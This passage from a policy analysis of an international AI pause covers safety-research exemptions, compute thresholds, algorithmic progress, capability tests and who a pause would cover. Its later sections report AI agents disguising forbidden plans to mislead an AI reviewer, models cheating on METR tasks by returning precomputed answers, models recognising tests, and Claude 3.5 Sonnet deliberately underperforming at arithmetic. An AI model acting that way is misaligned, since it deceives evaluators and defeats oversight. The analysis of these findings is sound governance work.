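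For all ten failures, the best method also improved the score on a benchmark that the agents had never seen. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger. Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap for deception, while human researchers closed 20%. Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison because the 28 researchers had up to eight hours to write down an idea but could not test and revise it, whereas the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. An agent costs about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a person.

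This was safety research only because of the benchmarks it used. If an operator replaced the deception tests with mathematics tests, the same automated researchers would be doing capability research. Chen and colleagues rejected methods that significantly lowered a model's scores in general knowledge, mathematics or following instructions, but not methods that raised them. That suits a company that wants its models to be safe and useful, but a laboratory working under an exemption would also need a limit on how much a method could raise those scores.

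In another experiment, the safety work resembled ordinary product development. A slightly weaker model, Claude Sonnet 5, prepared training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet gone through most of Anthropic's alignment training. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the best version scored 65% in an automated audit of the ten failures, compared with 72% for the model that Anthropic released. That version needed about 2,400 training examples, whereas Meta used over 1.4 million human comparisons for Llama 2-Chat. The result covers only those ten failures, but a company has to do this kind of work before it can sell a frontier model. A pause that exempts alignment training would therefore allow one of the last stages of frontier development to continue.

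Anthropic has also built agents to study how a weaker model can supervise the training of a stronger one, and says the agents outperformed human researchers. A solution could help people control systems that know more than they do. It would also let developers keep improving models on tasks that no person can grade.

A pause that stopped AI agents from doing AI research would also stop some of the cheapest safety research. But if the pause exempted safety projects, the agents' operators would spend it improving an automated research system that they could later use for any research.

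### Medical models and models for science

Useful applications range from narrow models to general ones. A model that outlines tumours on scans is easy to exempt because that is all it does. Developers train it to reproduce the outlines that radiologists have drawn on thousands of images, and it cannot read an article or write a program.

Suppose a company wants a general model to search for new antibiotics. The model has to read the scientific literature, suggest explanations, write code to analyse measurements and plan the next experiment. AI researchers do the same things, so if the company succeeds, it can also use the model to look for better ways to train AI. Offering the model only to biologists would do little to prevent this, since the company would still have it.

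Some medical applications also depend on general capability. One of the 12 benchmarks that Ren and colleagues used to calculate general capability is MedQA, a set of medical exam questions. A chatbot that answers doctors' questions therefore has more in common with the antibiotic model than with the tumour detector. The agreement proposed by Scher and colleagues prohibits training above 10²⁴ FLOP, but it lets an agency authorise exceptions in several categories, including "medical technology". A company could apply to train an enormous general model by calling it an assistant for hospitals, and although the agency could refuse, nothing in the category itself would be grounds for refusal.

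A stricter exemption could specify the model's inputs and outputs. It might allow scans and outlines but forbid training on general text or program code. An inspector could check this, but the rule would also exclude a program that summarises a patient's history or explains a diagnosis in plain words, because those tasks require language.

### Do safety researchers need stronger models?

Some critics of a pause object that safety research cannot get far unless models keep advancing. Engineers rarely get a complicated system right the first time, so they build it, see what goes wrong and fix it. During a pause, alignment researchers could test their ideas only on existing models, which these critics think developers already control fairly well. Before GPT-3 appeared in 2020, alignment researchers had no general-purpose model to study and spent their time on theory and toy experiments, much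 of which, in the critics' view, turned out to be irrelevant to modern systems. Learning from human feedback proved its value on large language models, but it also made them more capable, which the critics cite as evidence that safety and capability progress are almost inseparable. If they are right, an exemption for safety research will either achieve little or allow developers to build the next frontier model.

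The comparison with the years before GPT-3 is weak, because researchers who paused today would have far more to study. Scher and colleagues note that jailbreaks still work on current models, which also cheat on tasks and lie to users, despite their developers' best efforts. Chen and colleagues show that researchers can find remedies on small models that also help larger ones. Researchers can also sometimes see where a trend leads without a new model. Ren and colleagues compared existing models and found that sycophancy gets worse with capability.

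The critics have a stronger case about failures that no existing model shows. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that some failures may be new in frontier models and so have no benchmark, and that others may appear only when agents work for days. Scher and colleagues accept that more capable systems would have a better chance of solving the alignment problem, but object that creating them increases the risk of catastrophe.

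The critics' argument is much weaker if dangerous behaviour develops gradually, because researchers can then study early forms of it in today's models. If it instead appears suddenly above some level of capability, researchers cannot find it in today's models, but training a stronger model to look for it would be especially dangerous. Existing models offer enough unsolved problems for a six-month pause, but researchers might well run out of things to learn from them in a pause lasting decades, which Scher and colleagues consider possible.

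### Lists, reviews and compute caps

An agreement can exempt work by topic, by a decision on each project, or by the amount of compute it uses. All three let some dangerous work through and stop some harmless work.

| Form of exemption | Dangerous work it may permit | Harmless work it may stop |
|---|---|---|
| List of permitted topics | A larger model presented as progress on truthfulness | Research on a failure that nobody knew about when the drafters wrote the list |
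| Case-by-case review | A project whose effect on capability the reviewers do not foresee | A useful project that waits too long for a decision |
| Cap on compute | Small experiments that make all later training cheaper | Safety experiments that require training a realistic model from scratch |

A list is quick to apply and lets researchers know in advance whether their work is allowed, but it also gives them a reason to relabel other work as safety research. Ren and colleagues complain that people often treat research as safety work because a safety team published it, and that some researchers stress safety to attract grants. Researchers would be more tempted to relabel their work during a pause, because the label would decide whether it was legal. More precise entries would help. For example, the list could allow work that reduces calibration error but not work that merely improves the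 Brier score. But someone would have to revise the entries regularly as new models changed what each benchmark measured.

Reviewers can ignore the label and examine the project itself, but they have to predict its effects. Ren and colleagues found that plausible arguments about a safety topic poorly predicted its measured correlation with capability. The number of projects also makes review difficult, since the automated researchers produced 1,601 methods. An agency could use software to read the proposals, as Chen and colleagues did, and compare the results with the short papers that the agents wrote before training. In eight cases, however, an agent tried to mislead the AI reviewer by disguising a forbidden plan. None of these attempts produced a leading method, but the agents were not trying hard to avoid detection, as Chen and colleagues point out, and a company that wanted to abuse an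 exemption would try harder.

A cap on compute is easier to check. The draft agreement requires no approval for training runs below 10²² FLOP. An H200 performs at most about 10¹⁵ operations per second in the number format the agreement uses, so half an hour of training on one uses less than 2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. Even 1,601 such runs would together use less than a third of what the draft allows in a single unmonitored run. The cap would therefore permit this kind of safety research, but it would also permit small capability experiments, which Barnett found have produced many of the innovations in leading models.

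The same cap would obstruct other safety work. Suppose researchers want to test whether leaving dangerous material out of a model's pretraining data makes it safer. Training a model with seven billion parameters on two trillion tokens would take about 8 × 10²² FLOP, by the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token. Under the draft agreement, they would need written approval for the run from both the American and Chinese inspectors at the training site.

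Scher and colleagues combine the three forms. Small training runs need no permission, while larger ones go through review and must keep to the whitelist. The agency can presume approval or raise the limit for safety evaluations, medical technology and other work it considers safe. However, Article VIII still applies to groups training small models, so a safety group that needed no permission for an experiment might still be forbidden to publish the result.

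## Setting a limit that can be measured

A cap on compute is easier to check than a list of topics or a reviewer's forecast because it is a number. That gives drafters a reason to build the main prohibition around a number. Two inspectors could disagree about whether a new method raises capability "significantly", but with the same records they would agree on whether a training run used more than 10²⁴ FLOP. The developer can also calculate the figure before the run starts. Scher and colleagues cite the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, in which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to keep underground nuclear tests below 150 kilotons, and the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which limited the displacement of warships.

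A numerical limit can settle disputes only if everyone counts the same things. The naval negotiators had to specify that displacement excluded fuel and reserve feed water, and a limit on FLOP needs similar rules about what counts. It also becomes outdated faster than a limit on displacement. A ton of displacement meant much the same in 1936 as in 1922, but better algorithms let developers get more capability out of the same FLOP every year.

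### Counting the operations

The usual estimate of training compute is a product of three numbers:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a piece of text, usually a word or part of one. Predicting the next token takes roughly two operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more operations per parameter.

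The Chinese company DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens. The model has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for any one token. Its estimated training compute is therefore 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Using all 671 billion parameters in the calculation would give about 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is 18 times too much. The mistake would matter in Europe, where the legal threshold lies between the two results.

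Chip records allow a second estimate. DeepSeek reported about 2.66 million chip-hours for pretraining, on chips that calculate as fast as an H100. Dividing the FLOP by that time gives 3.4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second for each chip, about a third of its rated speed with 16-bit numbers. That is plausible because chips spend much of their time waiting for data. If a developer declared far fewer tokens than it had used, an inspector with the chip records could notice that the declaration didn't match them.

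The count also depends on the number format. An H100 is about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues counts the total number of operations or the equivalent in 16-bit operations, whichever is higher. A developer who switches to 8-bit numbers therefore finishes sooner but gets no larger allowance.

Existing rules depend heavily on developers' own compute figures. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) found that neither the European Union, the United States nor Britain had an independent technical way to check them. Companies do not necessarily track their compute, as *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) points out, so some developers may not know the exact figure.

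### The numbers in laws and proposals

Under Article 51 of the EU's AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP in total. The developer must then assess and reduce the model's systemic risks and report serious incidents, but the Act does not forbid any training run because of its size. The European Commission can apply the same duties to a smaller model if it judges the model's capabilities or impact to be equivalent. *Beyond Training*, a September 2026 survey by Ansari, still lists 10²⁵ FLOP as the threshold in force.

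California's threshold is ten times higher. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act applies to general-purpose models whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations, according to the law firm Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). President Biden's 2023 executive order set the same threshold for reporting to the federal government, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

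These thresholds trigger duties, but a pause needs a limit above which training must stop. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) compared eight proposals for international agreements and found that four named a compute limit. One is the proposal by Scher and colleagues. The other three, all from 2025, are by Al Ramiah and colleagues, Miotti and colleagues, and Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute. The last column of the table gives the number of H100 chips that could reach each threshold in 29 days, assuming each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second. That is about 40% of the chip's rated speed, slightly better than DeepSeek achieved.

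| Source of the threshold | FLOP | What happens above it | H100s needed to reach it in 29 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10²² | Approval and monitoring | 10 |
| Scher and colleagues, for post-training of older models | 10²³ | Ban | 100 |
| Scher and colleagues | 10²⁴ | Ban | 1,000 |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10²⁵ | Ban | 10,000 |
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | Duties to manage risk | 10,000 |
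| Miotti and colleagues; Aguirre | 10²⁵ | Licence | 10,000 |
| California | 10²⁶ | Transparency duties | 100,000 |
| Miotti and colleagues; Aguirre | 10²⁷ | Ban | 1,000,000 |

The limits in the proposed bans differ by a factor of 1,000 because nobody knows how much compute it takes to produce a dangerous model. Scher and colleagues chose a low limit of 10²⁴ FLOP for that reason and describe it as a guess. Between 50 and 100 models had exceeded that limit by mid-2025, so it would forbid developers from repeating work they have already done. Under a limit of 10²⁷ FLOP, a developer could still train a model with 300 times the compute of DeepSeek-V3.

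Miotti and colleagues also propose a limit on speed, as does Aguirre, who would forbid computing systems faster than 10²⁰ FLOP per second, roughly the rated speed of 100,000 H100s. A system at that limit would need almost four months to reach 10²⁷ FLOP, so other countries would have some time to react if its owner broke the agreement.

A low limit gives more protection but is harder to enforce, because a smaller site can exceed it. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that finding hidden sites is the first part of enforcement to fail as the limit falls, and that detection gets much harder below about 10,000 H100-equivalents. A hidden site with 1,000 H100s could exceed the limit in the draft agreement within a month but would need about 80 years to reach 10²⁷ FLOP.

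Whoever sets the threshold also has to decide who may change it. The largest training runs grow about fivefold each year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, so a threshold that covers a handful of models when legislators choose it soon covers many. The AI Act (as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu) requires the Commission to amend its thresholds as technology evolves. California legislators instead removed the Attorney General's power to adjust which developers the bill covers and asked for an annual report with recommendations, according to a State Assembly analysis. In the draft agreement, the thirty-day emergency power and the American and Chinese vetoes also apply to the compute limits.

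### What sixteen chips can do

The draft agreement also limits computing power outside monitored sites. Anyone may keep up to 16 H100-equivalents, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. At 4 × 10¹⁴ useful FLOP per second per chip, 16 chips perform 6.4 × 10¹⁵ operations per second. The time they need to reach each threshold follows by division:

- 10²² FLOP ÷ 6.4 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second ≈ 1.6 million seconds, or 18 days
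- 10²³ FLOP takes ten times as long, or about six months
- 10²⁴ FLOP takes about five years

Scher and colleagues assume 8-bit numbers and half the rated speed, so they calculate 7.3 days for 10²² operations and two years for 10²⁴. On either calculation, the two limits support each other, because the owner of 16 chips could secretly carry out training that needs approval but would need a very long time to reach the prohibited amount.

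The protection is weaker for existing models. Many are open-weight, so nobody can recall them. Scher and colleagues added the limit of 10²³ FLOP to prevent large modifications, but sixteen unmonitored chips could exceed it in six months, or in about ten weeks on the more optimistic assumptions, if the model fits in their memory.

An owner could also combine several permitted sets of chips. Ten sets working together would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in six months. This would be illegal, because the draft treats chips that work together as one cluster even if they are in different buildings, but someone would have to discover that the sets were connected.

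### How fast the limit would have to fall

These times are for a fixed amount of compute, but the parties want to keep a level of capability out of reach, and algorithmic progress reduces the compute needed for it. If the compute needed shrinks by a factor of *r* each year, a limit that starts at 10²⁴ FLOP has to fall to 10²⁴ ÷ *r*ᵗ after *t* years. The table shows the limit and how long 16 H100s would take to reach it when *r* is 3 or 60, the two ends of the range that Barnett cites, and when it is 10, a middle value.

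| Time since the pause began | Progress of 3× a year | Progress of 10× a year | Progress of 60× a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 10²⁴ FLOP; 5 years | 10²⁴ FLOP; 5 years | 10²⁴ FLOP; 5 years |
| 1 year | 3.3 × 10²³ FLOP; 20 months | 10²³ FLOP; 6 months | 1.7 × 10²² FLOP; 30 days |
| 2 years | 1.1 × 10²³ FLOP; 7 months | 10²² FLOP; 18 days | 2.8 × 10²⁰ FLOP; 12 hours |
| 3 years | 3.7 × 10²² FLOP; 10 weeks | 10²¹ FLOP; 2 days | 4.6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP; 12 minutes |

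The permitted number of unmonitored chips would have to shrink at the same rate. After two and a half years of progress at the lower rate, or eight months at the higher one, a single H100 could do what 16 could do at the start. Barnett thinks compute controls would probably become infeasible if one consumer graphics card could train a catastrophically dangerous model.

These calculations assume that progress continues at its earlier pace. The research restrictions in the draft agreement are meant to slow progress, so the table shows what would happen if they failed completely. The calculations also assume a steady rate of progress, which researchers find hard to measure.

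The estimate of 3 comes from Ho and colleagues, who in 2024 studied the pretraining of language models from 2012 to 2023. The estimate of 60 comes from a post by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), which covers models from 2023 to 2025 and includes post-training. For each of several scores on a capability index, the post picks out the models that reached the score with less compute than any before them, and fits a line to show how fast the compute needed fell. A weighted average of the lines gives a factor of about 60 a year, but their median gives 16. The post's forecast for the following year is 20, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200.

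*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* measures catch-up progress, which is how quickly later developers can match a capability that someone else has already reached. Latecomers have advantages, such as training on a stronger model's answers. They could still do this with existing models during a pause, so catch-up might continue quickly below the present frontier. Nobody could use this method to get beyond the frontier, because no stronger model would exist to learn from. A limit meant to prevent unprecedented capabilities may therefore not have to fall as fast as one meant to keep today's capabilities from spreading. A LessWrong reader separately objected that the post's estimates, though reasonable for the falling cost of benchmark scores, were too high for algorithmic progress itself.

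Other estimates don't narrow the range much. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) compared individual models of similar capability and found that the compute needed to reach the same level fell by a factor of between 2 and 400 a year, with a median of about 10. It calls the method "quite unreliable". Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* collected published estimates ranging from 1.1 to 300 times a year, and gives a best guess of 10, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50. The rate is hard to estimate because developers often keep their training compute secret, benchmarks soon become too easy to track progress over many years, and public data on post-training is too limited to work out a trend.

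Algorithmic progress may not even have a constant yearly rate. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compared the Transformer with the LSTM, its predecessor in language models. Epoch AI reports that the Transformer reduced the compute needed by a factor of 6.3 in training runs of 10¹⁵ FLOP and by a factor of 26 in runs of 3 × 10¹⁶, so its advantage grew with the size of the run. Some of the apparently steady progress therefore came from using a few inventions in ever larger runs, and a cap would stop the runs from growing. Extended to 10²³ FLOP, the results imply progress of only 2.23 times a year. At that rate, the limit would take almost three years to fall by a factor of ten.

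That would help the drafters of a pause, but there is little evidence for it. The experiments used at most 10¹⁸ FLOP, a millionth of the limit in the draft agreement, and they did not cover post-training or better data. Epoch AI suspects that better data account for most of the progress. Developers could keep improving their data under a cap, and the gains might well continue at the same pace.

A treaty could lower the limit each year on a fixed schedule, but the drafters would have to choose a rate. If they divided the limit by 3 each year when the correct factor was 10, it would be 11 times too high after two years. If they divided it by 60, it would soon forbid training that a university group can do in an afternoon. The draft agreement has no schedule. Its agency would test models whose training falls between the monitored and forbidden thresholds, and would propose a lower limit if those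 models became more capable. The agency would therefore rely on test results instead of a forecast, but it would see only declared models, and either the United States or China could block the lower limit after thirty days.

### What the count leaves out

Even an accurate count of training compute misses some of what makes a model capable. Lawmakers have partly closed this gap by counting post-training. California's threshold includes compute used for later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications, as Orrick explains. The draft agreement also counts post-training.

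Post-training can add a lot of capability with little compute. Scher and colleagues put the training compute for DeepSeek-V3 at about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and for DeepSeek-R1, the reasoning model built from it, at about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP including V3's training. A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, and R1 was much better than V3 at mathematics and programming. A limit that counts every FLOP equally would barely distinguish the two models. Scher and colleagues therefore set a lower limit for post-training older models, but it appears to apply to each run separately, so a developer could try to avoid it by splitting the work into several runs.

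The compute used to generate synthetic data is harder to count. Suppose a company uses a model with 37 billion active parameters per token to write a trillion tokens of lessons and worked examples, then trains a smaller model with seven billion parameters on them. Writing the text takes about two operations per parameter per token, or 7.4 × 10²² FLOP in total, and training the smaller model takes 4.2 × 10²² FLOP. The draft agreement defines a training run as computation that optimises parameters, so it seems to count only the training, although writing the text takes more compute. The EU counts both, because a recital of the AI Act, on artificialintelligenceact.eu, includes the compute for all activities intended to enhance a model's capabilities before its release and lists synthetic data generation as one of them.

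Counting the compute used to generate a model's training text still leaves out the compute used to train the "teacher" model that wrote it. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, a small language model that learned from a larger one. It kept 97% of the larger model's capabilities with only 3% as much training compute. If the law added the teacher's compute to the total for every model that learned from it, small models trained on a frontier model's output would count as frontier models. If the law left the teacher's compute out, a developer could transfer capability to a model below the threshold.

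Longer inference adds capability without further training. If a model solves a difficult programming problem in 5% of its attempts, and a user lets it try 100 times and runs automatic tests on every answer, the chance of at least one correct solution is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 99.4%. This works best when a program can check the answers, but reasoning models also improve on other tasks when they run for longer. In Ansari's illustration, repeated attempts and longer reasoning let a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP match one trained with 10²⁶. None of the thresholds in his survey accounts for inference.

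*A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* recommends including inference in any measure of performance that uses compute. But whoever drafts the limit would have to decide which inference to count. A popular chatbot may use far more compute over its lifetime on short, harmless conversations than a small team uses on one long and dangerous task. A limit for each task would fit the problem better, but users could evade it by dividing a task into parts. As a partial answer, Barnett suggests that if inference becomes dangerous only in very large amounts, it may need large clusters, which inspectors would be monitoring anyway.

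Adding tools to a model takes almost no FLOP. Programmers can give it a web browser, a place to store notes and software that prompts it to continue after each step. Ansari describes how such scaffolding can turn a model of modest ability into a powerful agent. The draft agreement's whitelist of approved techniques does not cover this work, because it applies only to training methods that change a model's parameters. A limit on single training runs also misses the compute that developers spend on many small experiments to find better algorithms.

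### A first filter or a boundary

In 2024 Sara Hooker, who then led the research lab of the AI company Cohere, called existing compute thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". She argued that the relation between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly. Smaller models regularly overtook larger ones from a year or two earlier, and developers were finding ways to improve models after training. She also objected that no model in use at the time met the 10²⁶ threshold of the American executive order, and that the rule therefore addressed imagined future risks and overlooked present ones.

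Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler defended thresholds in the same year, but only for a limited purpose. They argued that training compute correlates with capability, that developers can estimate it before training and that outsiders can verify it. In their view, no other available measure had all these advantages. They therefore wanted regulators to use compute as a first filter to pick out models that deserve closer attention. Tests and risk assessments would then determine which safeguards a model needs. Heim and Koessler agreed with Hooker that compute alone is a poor measure of risk.

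Later work has mostly strengthened Hooker's factual claims but kept the threshold as a filter. Pistillo and Villalobos, whose work Ansari summarises, identified four ways to produce a highly capable model while staying under a threshold: fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing parts of existing models, expanding a model after its first training, and using more inference. In 2025, Erben and colleagues proposed a detailed method for measuring and updating the European threshold, but left inference as an open problem. Ansari concludes that thresholds are necessary for finding potentially dangerous models but insufficient for governing them.

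Errors in a compute threshold matter more for a pause than for the filter Heim and Koessler argue for. If a filter catches a harmless model, its developer has to do some extra testing, and if it misses a dangerous one, the European Commission can still add the model to the list. A ban would stop anyone from building the harmless model, and a dangerous model that escaped it might defeat the purpose of the pause. The case for using compute as a filter therefore does not show that it is good enough as a boundary. The draft agreement uses it as both, with a filter at 10²² FLOP and a boundary at 10²⁴. Setting the boundary very low, as Scher and colleagues do, reduces the chance of missing a dangerous model but blocks many more harmless ones.

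### Limiting capability directly

A pause could instead forbid models that can do certain things, such as carry out AI research without human help. Altman and Brockman's proposal for successive capability thresholds takes this approach. A capability limit is closer to what people fear, and more efficient algorithms would not weaken it, because it would apply to a model with the forbidden abilities whether training took 10²⁷ FLOP or 10²³.

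The main drawback is that nobody can test a model before it exists. Barnett points out that a company could not prove it had deleted every copy of a dangerous model, since the parameters of the largest open-weight models take up only about a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary disk. A model that takes 10,000 or more chips to train can run on a few. Testing during training would help, and the draft agreement lets the agency request intermediate versions of a model and halt the run if they show worrying abilities. But a version that passes may still become dangerous after post-training or with better tools.

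Measuring capability has also become harder. One of the most widely used measures is the time horizon from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. METR estimates how long skilled people need to complete each task in a large set, mostly in software and research, and has the model attempt the same tasks. It then fits a curve to the model's success rate, which falls as the tasks get longer. The time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. A treaty could, in principle, forbid any model with a horizon above, say, 40 hours.

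Nobody can yet reliably tell which models exceed that limit. In May 2026, METR warned in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. METR estimates a model's horizon by fitting a curve to its successes and failures, and the strongest models now fail too few tasks to fix the curve's position. METR could only say that the horizon of Claude Mythos Preview was at least 16 hours. Longer tasks would solve the problem for a while, but they are expensive because skilled people have to spend days or weeks on each one to show how long it takes.

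The score also depends on how the testers treat cheating. In examples that METR published in 2025, models asked to write a faster program instead found and returned the answer that the scoring software had already calculated. Suppose a model solves 50 of 100 tasks honestly, cheats on 15 and fails the remaining 35. Its success rate is 50% if the testers count cheating as failure, 59% if they leave those tasks out, and 65% if they accept the results. A legal threshold of 55% would permit the model under the first rule and forbid it under the other two. It is not obvious which rule to use, because a model that cheats may have been unable to do the task, or may have been able to do it but found an easier way to a high score.

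Some models can also tell when someone is testing them. In 2025, Needham and colleagues showed several models a mixture of test transcripts and records of real use. Given one of each, Gemini 2.5 Pro would pick out the test 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people and 50% for guessing. A model that recognises a test could distort the result by answering wrongly on purpose. In a 2024 experiment by Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI systems, Claude 3.5 Sonnet deliberately gave more wrong answers in arithmetic after reading that a high score would lead its operators to remove that ability. A capability limit would create a similar situation, since a high score would stop the model's development. The developer would also have a reason to want a low score, and could get one by giving the model poor instructions or too little time.

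A capability test gives better grounds for stopping a project than for letting it continue. If a model completes a dangerous task under supervision, and the testers have ruled out cheating, then it has the ability. If it fails, it may lack the ability, or it may have needed more time, better tools or an incentive to succeed. A pause that let developers continue until a model crossed the line would therefore rely on failed tests, which are less conclusive. A compute limit can at least prevent the largest training runs from starting while testers work out what existing models can do.

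## Listing who must stop

A treaty can limit training compute without naming anyone, because the limit applies to whoever has enough chips. But restricting research requires identifying the researchers, because someone has to tell them that their work has become illegal, and inspectors have to know where to look. Article IX of the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues gives part of this job to an agency in each state, which would keep in touch with researchers and organisations in areas "adjacent to restricted research".

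### From frontier companies to individuals

Frontier companies are the most obvious candidates because they compete for customers and investors, announce their models and use so many chips that they would struggle to hide. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates the computing power five of them were using in December 2025: about 1.74 million H100-equivalents at OpenAI, 1.58 million at Google DeepMind, 1.19 million at Anthropic, 1 million at Meta's superintelligence lab and 0.6 million at SpaceXAI. The estimates are rough, and DeepMind's true figure could be anywhere from 1 million to 2.5 million. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* puts the world total at 17.1 million H100-equivalents, so the five developers were using roughly a third of it.

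Developers often do not own the chips they use. OpenAI and Anthropic rent almost all of theirs, while Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. If a pause applied only to developers, a cloud company could rent the idle chips to a newcomer not on the list. A drafter would therefore want to list chip owners too, including those that train no frontier models.

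Publishers of open-weight models range from companies looking for customers to nonprofits that want scientists to be able to study the models. They have fewer chips than the frontier companies but are just as easy to find. Many of the strongest open-weight models come from Chinese companies such as Moonshot, Z.ai and DeepSeek. Epoch AI estimates that one recent model from each of these three took between 4 and 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, several times the limit in the draft agreement. Some publishers also get strong results from small models. Stanford HAI reports that OLMo 3.1 Think 32B, from the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI, performs about as well as xAI's Grok 4 on several benchmarks with nearly 90 times fewer parameters. Stanford HAI attributes this to careful selection and cleaning of the training data.

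If a pause left out the publishers of open-weight models, they could soon catch up with the companies that had stopped. Since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months on Epoch AI's index of general capability. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists longer lags of six to seven months in cyber capabilities and about seven months on a test of reasoning about furniture assembly. *How far behind are open models* found that the gap was almost twice as large on private benchmarks as on public ones. But the private tests may exaggerate the gap, because testers often run the open models through outside hosting companies, which can lower their scores.

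Even if the true lag were eight months, publishers who kept up their present pace would reach the paused companies' level within a year. Their pace after that is less certain, because they would no longer have stronger models to learn from. Individuals would follow soon after, since Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card match frontier performance within a year or less.

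University researchers mostly want to make discoveries and publish them. They have few chips, and outsiders may hear of their work only when a paper appears. Scher expects that academics who defied a pause for ideological reasons would make progress slowly or through a new approach to AI, if at all.

State and military laboratories are harder to list. Their motive is national security, their budgets can be very large, and a government may deny that a laboratory exists. Even their known data centres would cause disputes. Scher and colleagues point out that armed forces and intelligence agencies may have more than 16 H100-equivalents for non-AI purposes and may not want this hardware monitored. The draft agreement keeps such sites under its rules but allows more automated checks and less access for foreign inspectors. Scher and colleagues concede that these terms could hurt the agreement if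 other parties considered them unfair.

Chip designers and makers want to sell more and better chips, whatever their customers do with them. The leading AI chips depend on very few companies. Nvidia's chips provide over 60% of the world's AI compute, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost every leading AI chip, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced circuits. Scher and colleagues therefore suggest that states could monitor these companies instead of their individual engineers, since a small group of defectors would struggle to build a chip factory. But a pause on chip research would depend on Taiwan and the Netherlands as well as the United States and China.

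Individuals may work on AI for money, out of curiosity or because they believe in it. The draft agreement's research restrictions apply to them too, but it lets them keep up to 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored sites. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of eight H100s in the world.

### Compute by country

Since 2022, 72% of the world's AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips made in China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. The estimates rely on customs records, which smugglers try to evade. In a separate study, Epoch AI estimated that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. The middle estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of all the AI compute in the country.

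A pause by the United States and China would cover more than four-fifths of the world's AI compute. Applying the remaining 18% to Stanford HAI's world total gives about 3 million H100-equivalents, enough for 3,000 clusters of 1,000 chips. Each cluster could exceed the draft agreement's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in about a month. Many of these chips are probably scattered or busy with other work, but a government or company that wanted to train a large model could find enough of them.

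Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If China paused too but nobody enforced the rules elsewhere, they think the next developer would need a couple of years. These are informal guesses, but they suggest that a joint pause could last much longer than a US-only one before the list had to include the rest of the world.

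### How many people the list would contain

In their notes to Article IX, Scher and colleagues estimate the number of people involved. They say it is feasible to follow a significant fraction of the top researchers because there are so few. For each group, the last column of the table gives a definition of restricted research that would put that group on the list.

| Group | Estimate | Basis of the estimate | Definition that would cover the group |
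|---|---|---|---|
| People critical to frontier development | Hundreds | David Luan, who headed Amazon's AGI research lab, put the number he would trust with a frontier model's budget at "sub-150" | Leading the development of a frontier model |
| Technical staff of top AI companies | 5,000 | 2,708 names in six lists of contributors, plus an allowance for other companies | Work aimed at ASI |
| Attendees of top AI conferences | 70,000 | No calculation given | Any improvement in training general-purpose models |
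| Employees of hardware companies | 1 million | 896,000 employees at ten companies | Design and manufacture of AI chips |
| People with basic technical knowledge of AI | Millions or tens of millions | 8 million users of the model-sharing site Hugging Face; 4.8 million students of one online course | AI research in the broadest sense |

Only a little over half of the 5,000 figure comes from names on the six lists. The lists are from papers and announcements about GPT-5, Gemini 1.5, Llama 3, DeepSeek-V3, Qwen3 and Kimi K2, and Gemini 1.5 alone accounts for 1,135 of the names. Anthropic and xAI publish too little for a count, so Scher and colleagues raised the total to 5,000 to cover them and any other companies with enough talent.

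The hardware total, by contrast, is too high, because 471,000 of the 896,000 employees work for Samsung and Huawei, which also make telephones and many other products. Scher and colleagues think that the whole hardware industry may have only a few thousand crucial researchers. Adding everyone at these companies to a list of conference attendees would make it more than ten times as long, while adding only the crucial chip researchers would hardly lengthen it.

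Small changes in wording can also change who is on the list. The inventors of the faster optimiser would not be on a list of people who aim at ASI, but the strict commentary to Article VIII would add them, along with many of the 70,000 people at the conferences. The article's ban on assisting prohibited research would also add people who do no research, such as lecturers and editors. An agency could monitor the technical staff of a few companies closely, but for a list of 70,000 it would have to rely much more on people obeying the law voluntarily.

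### Can small groups be left out?

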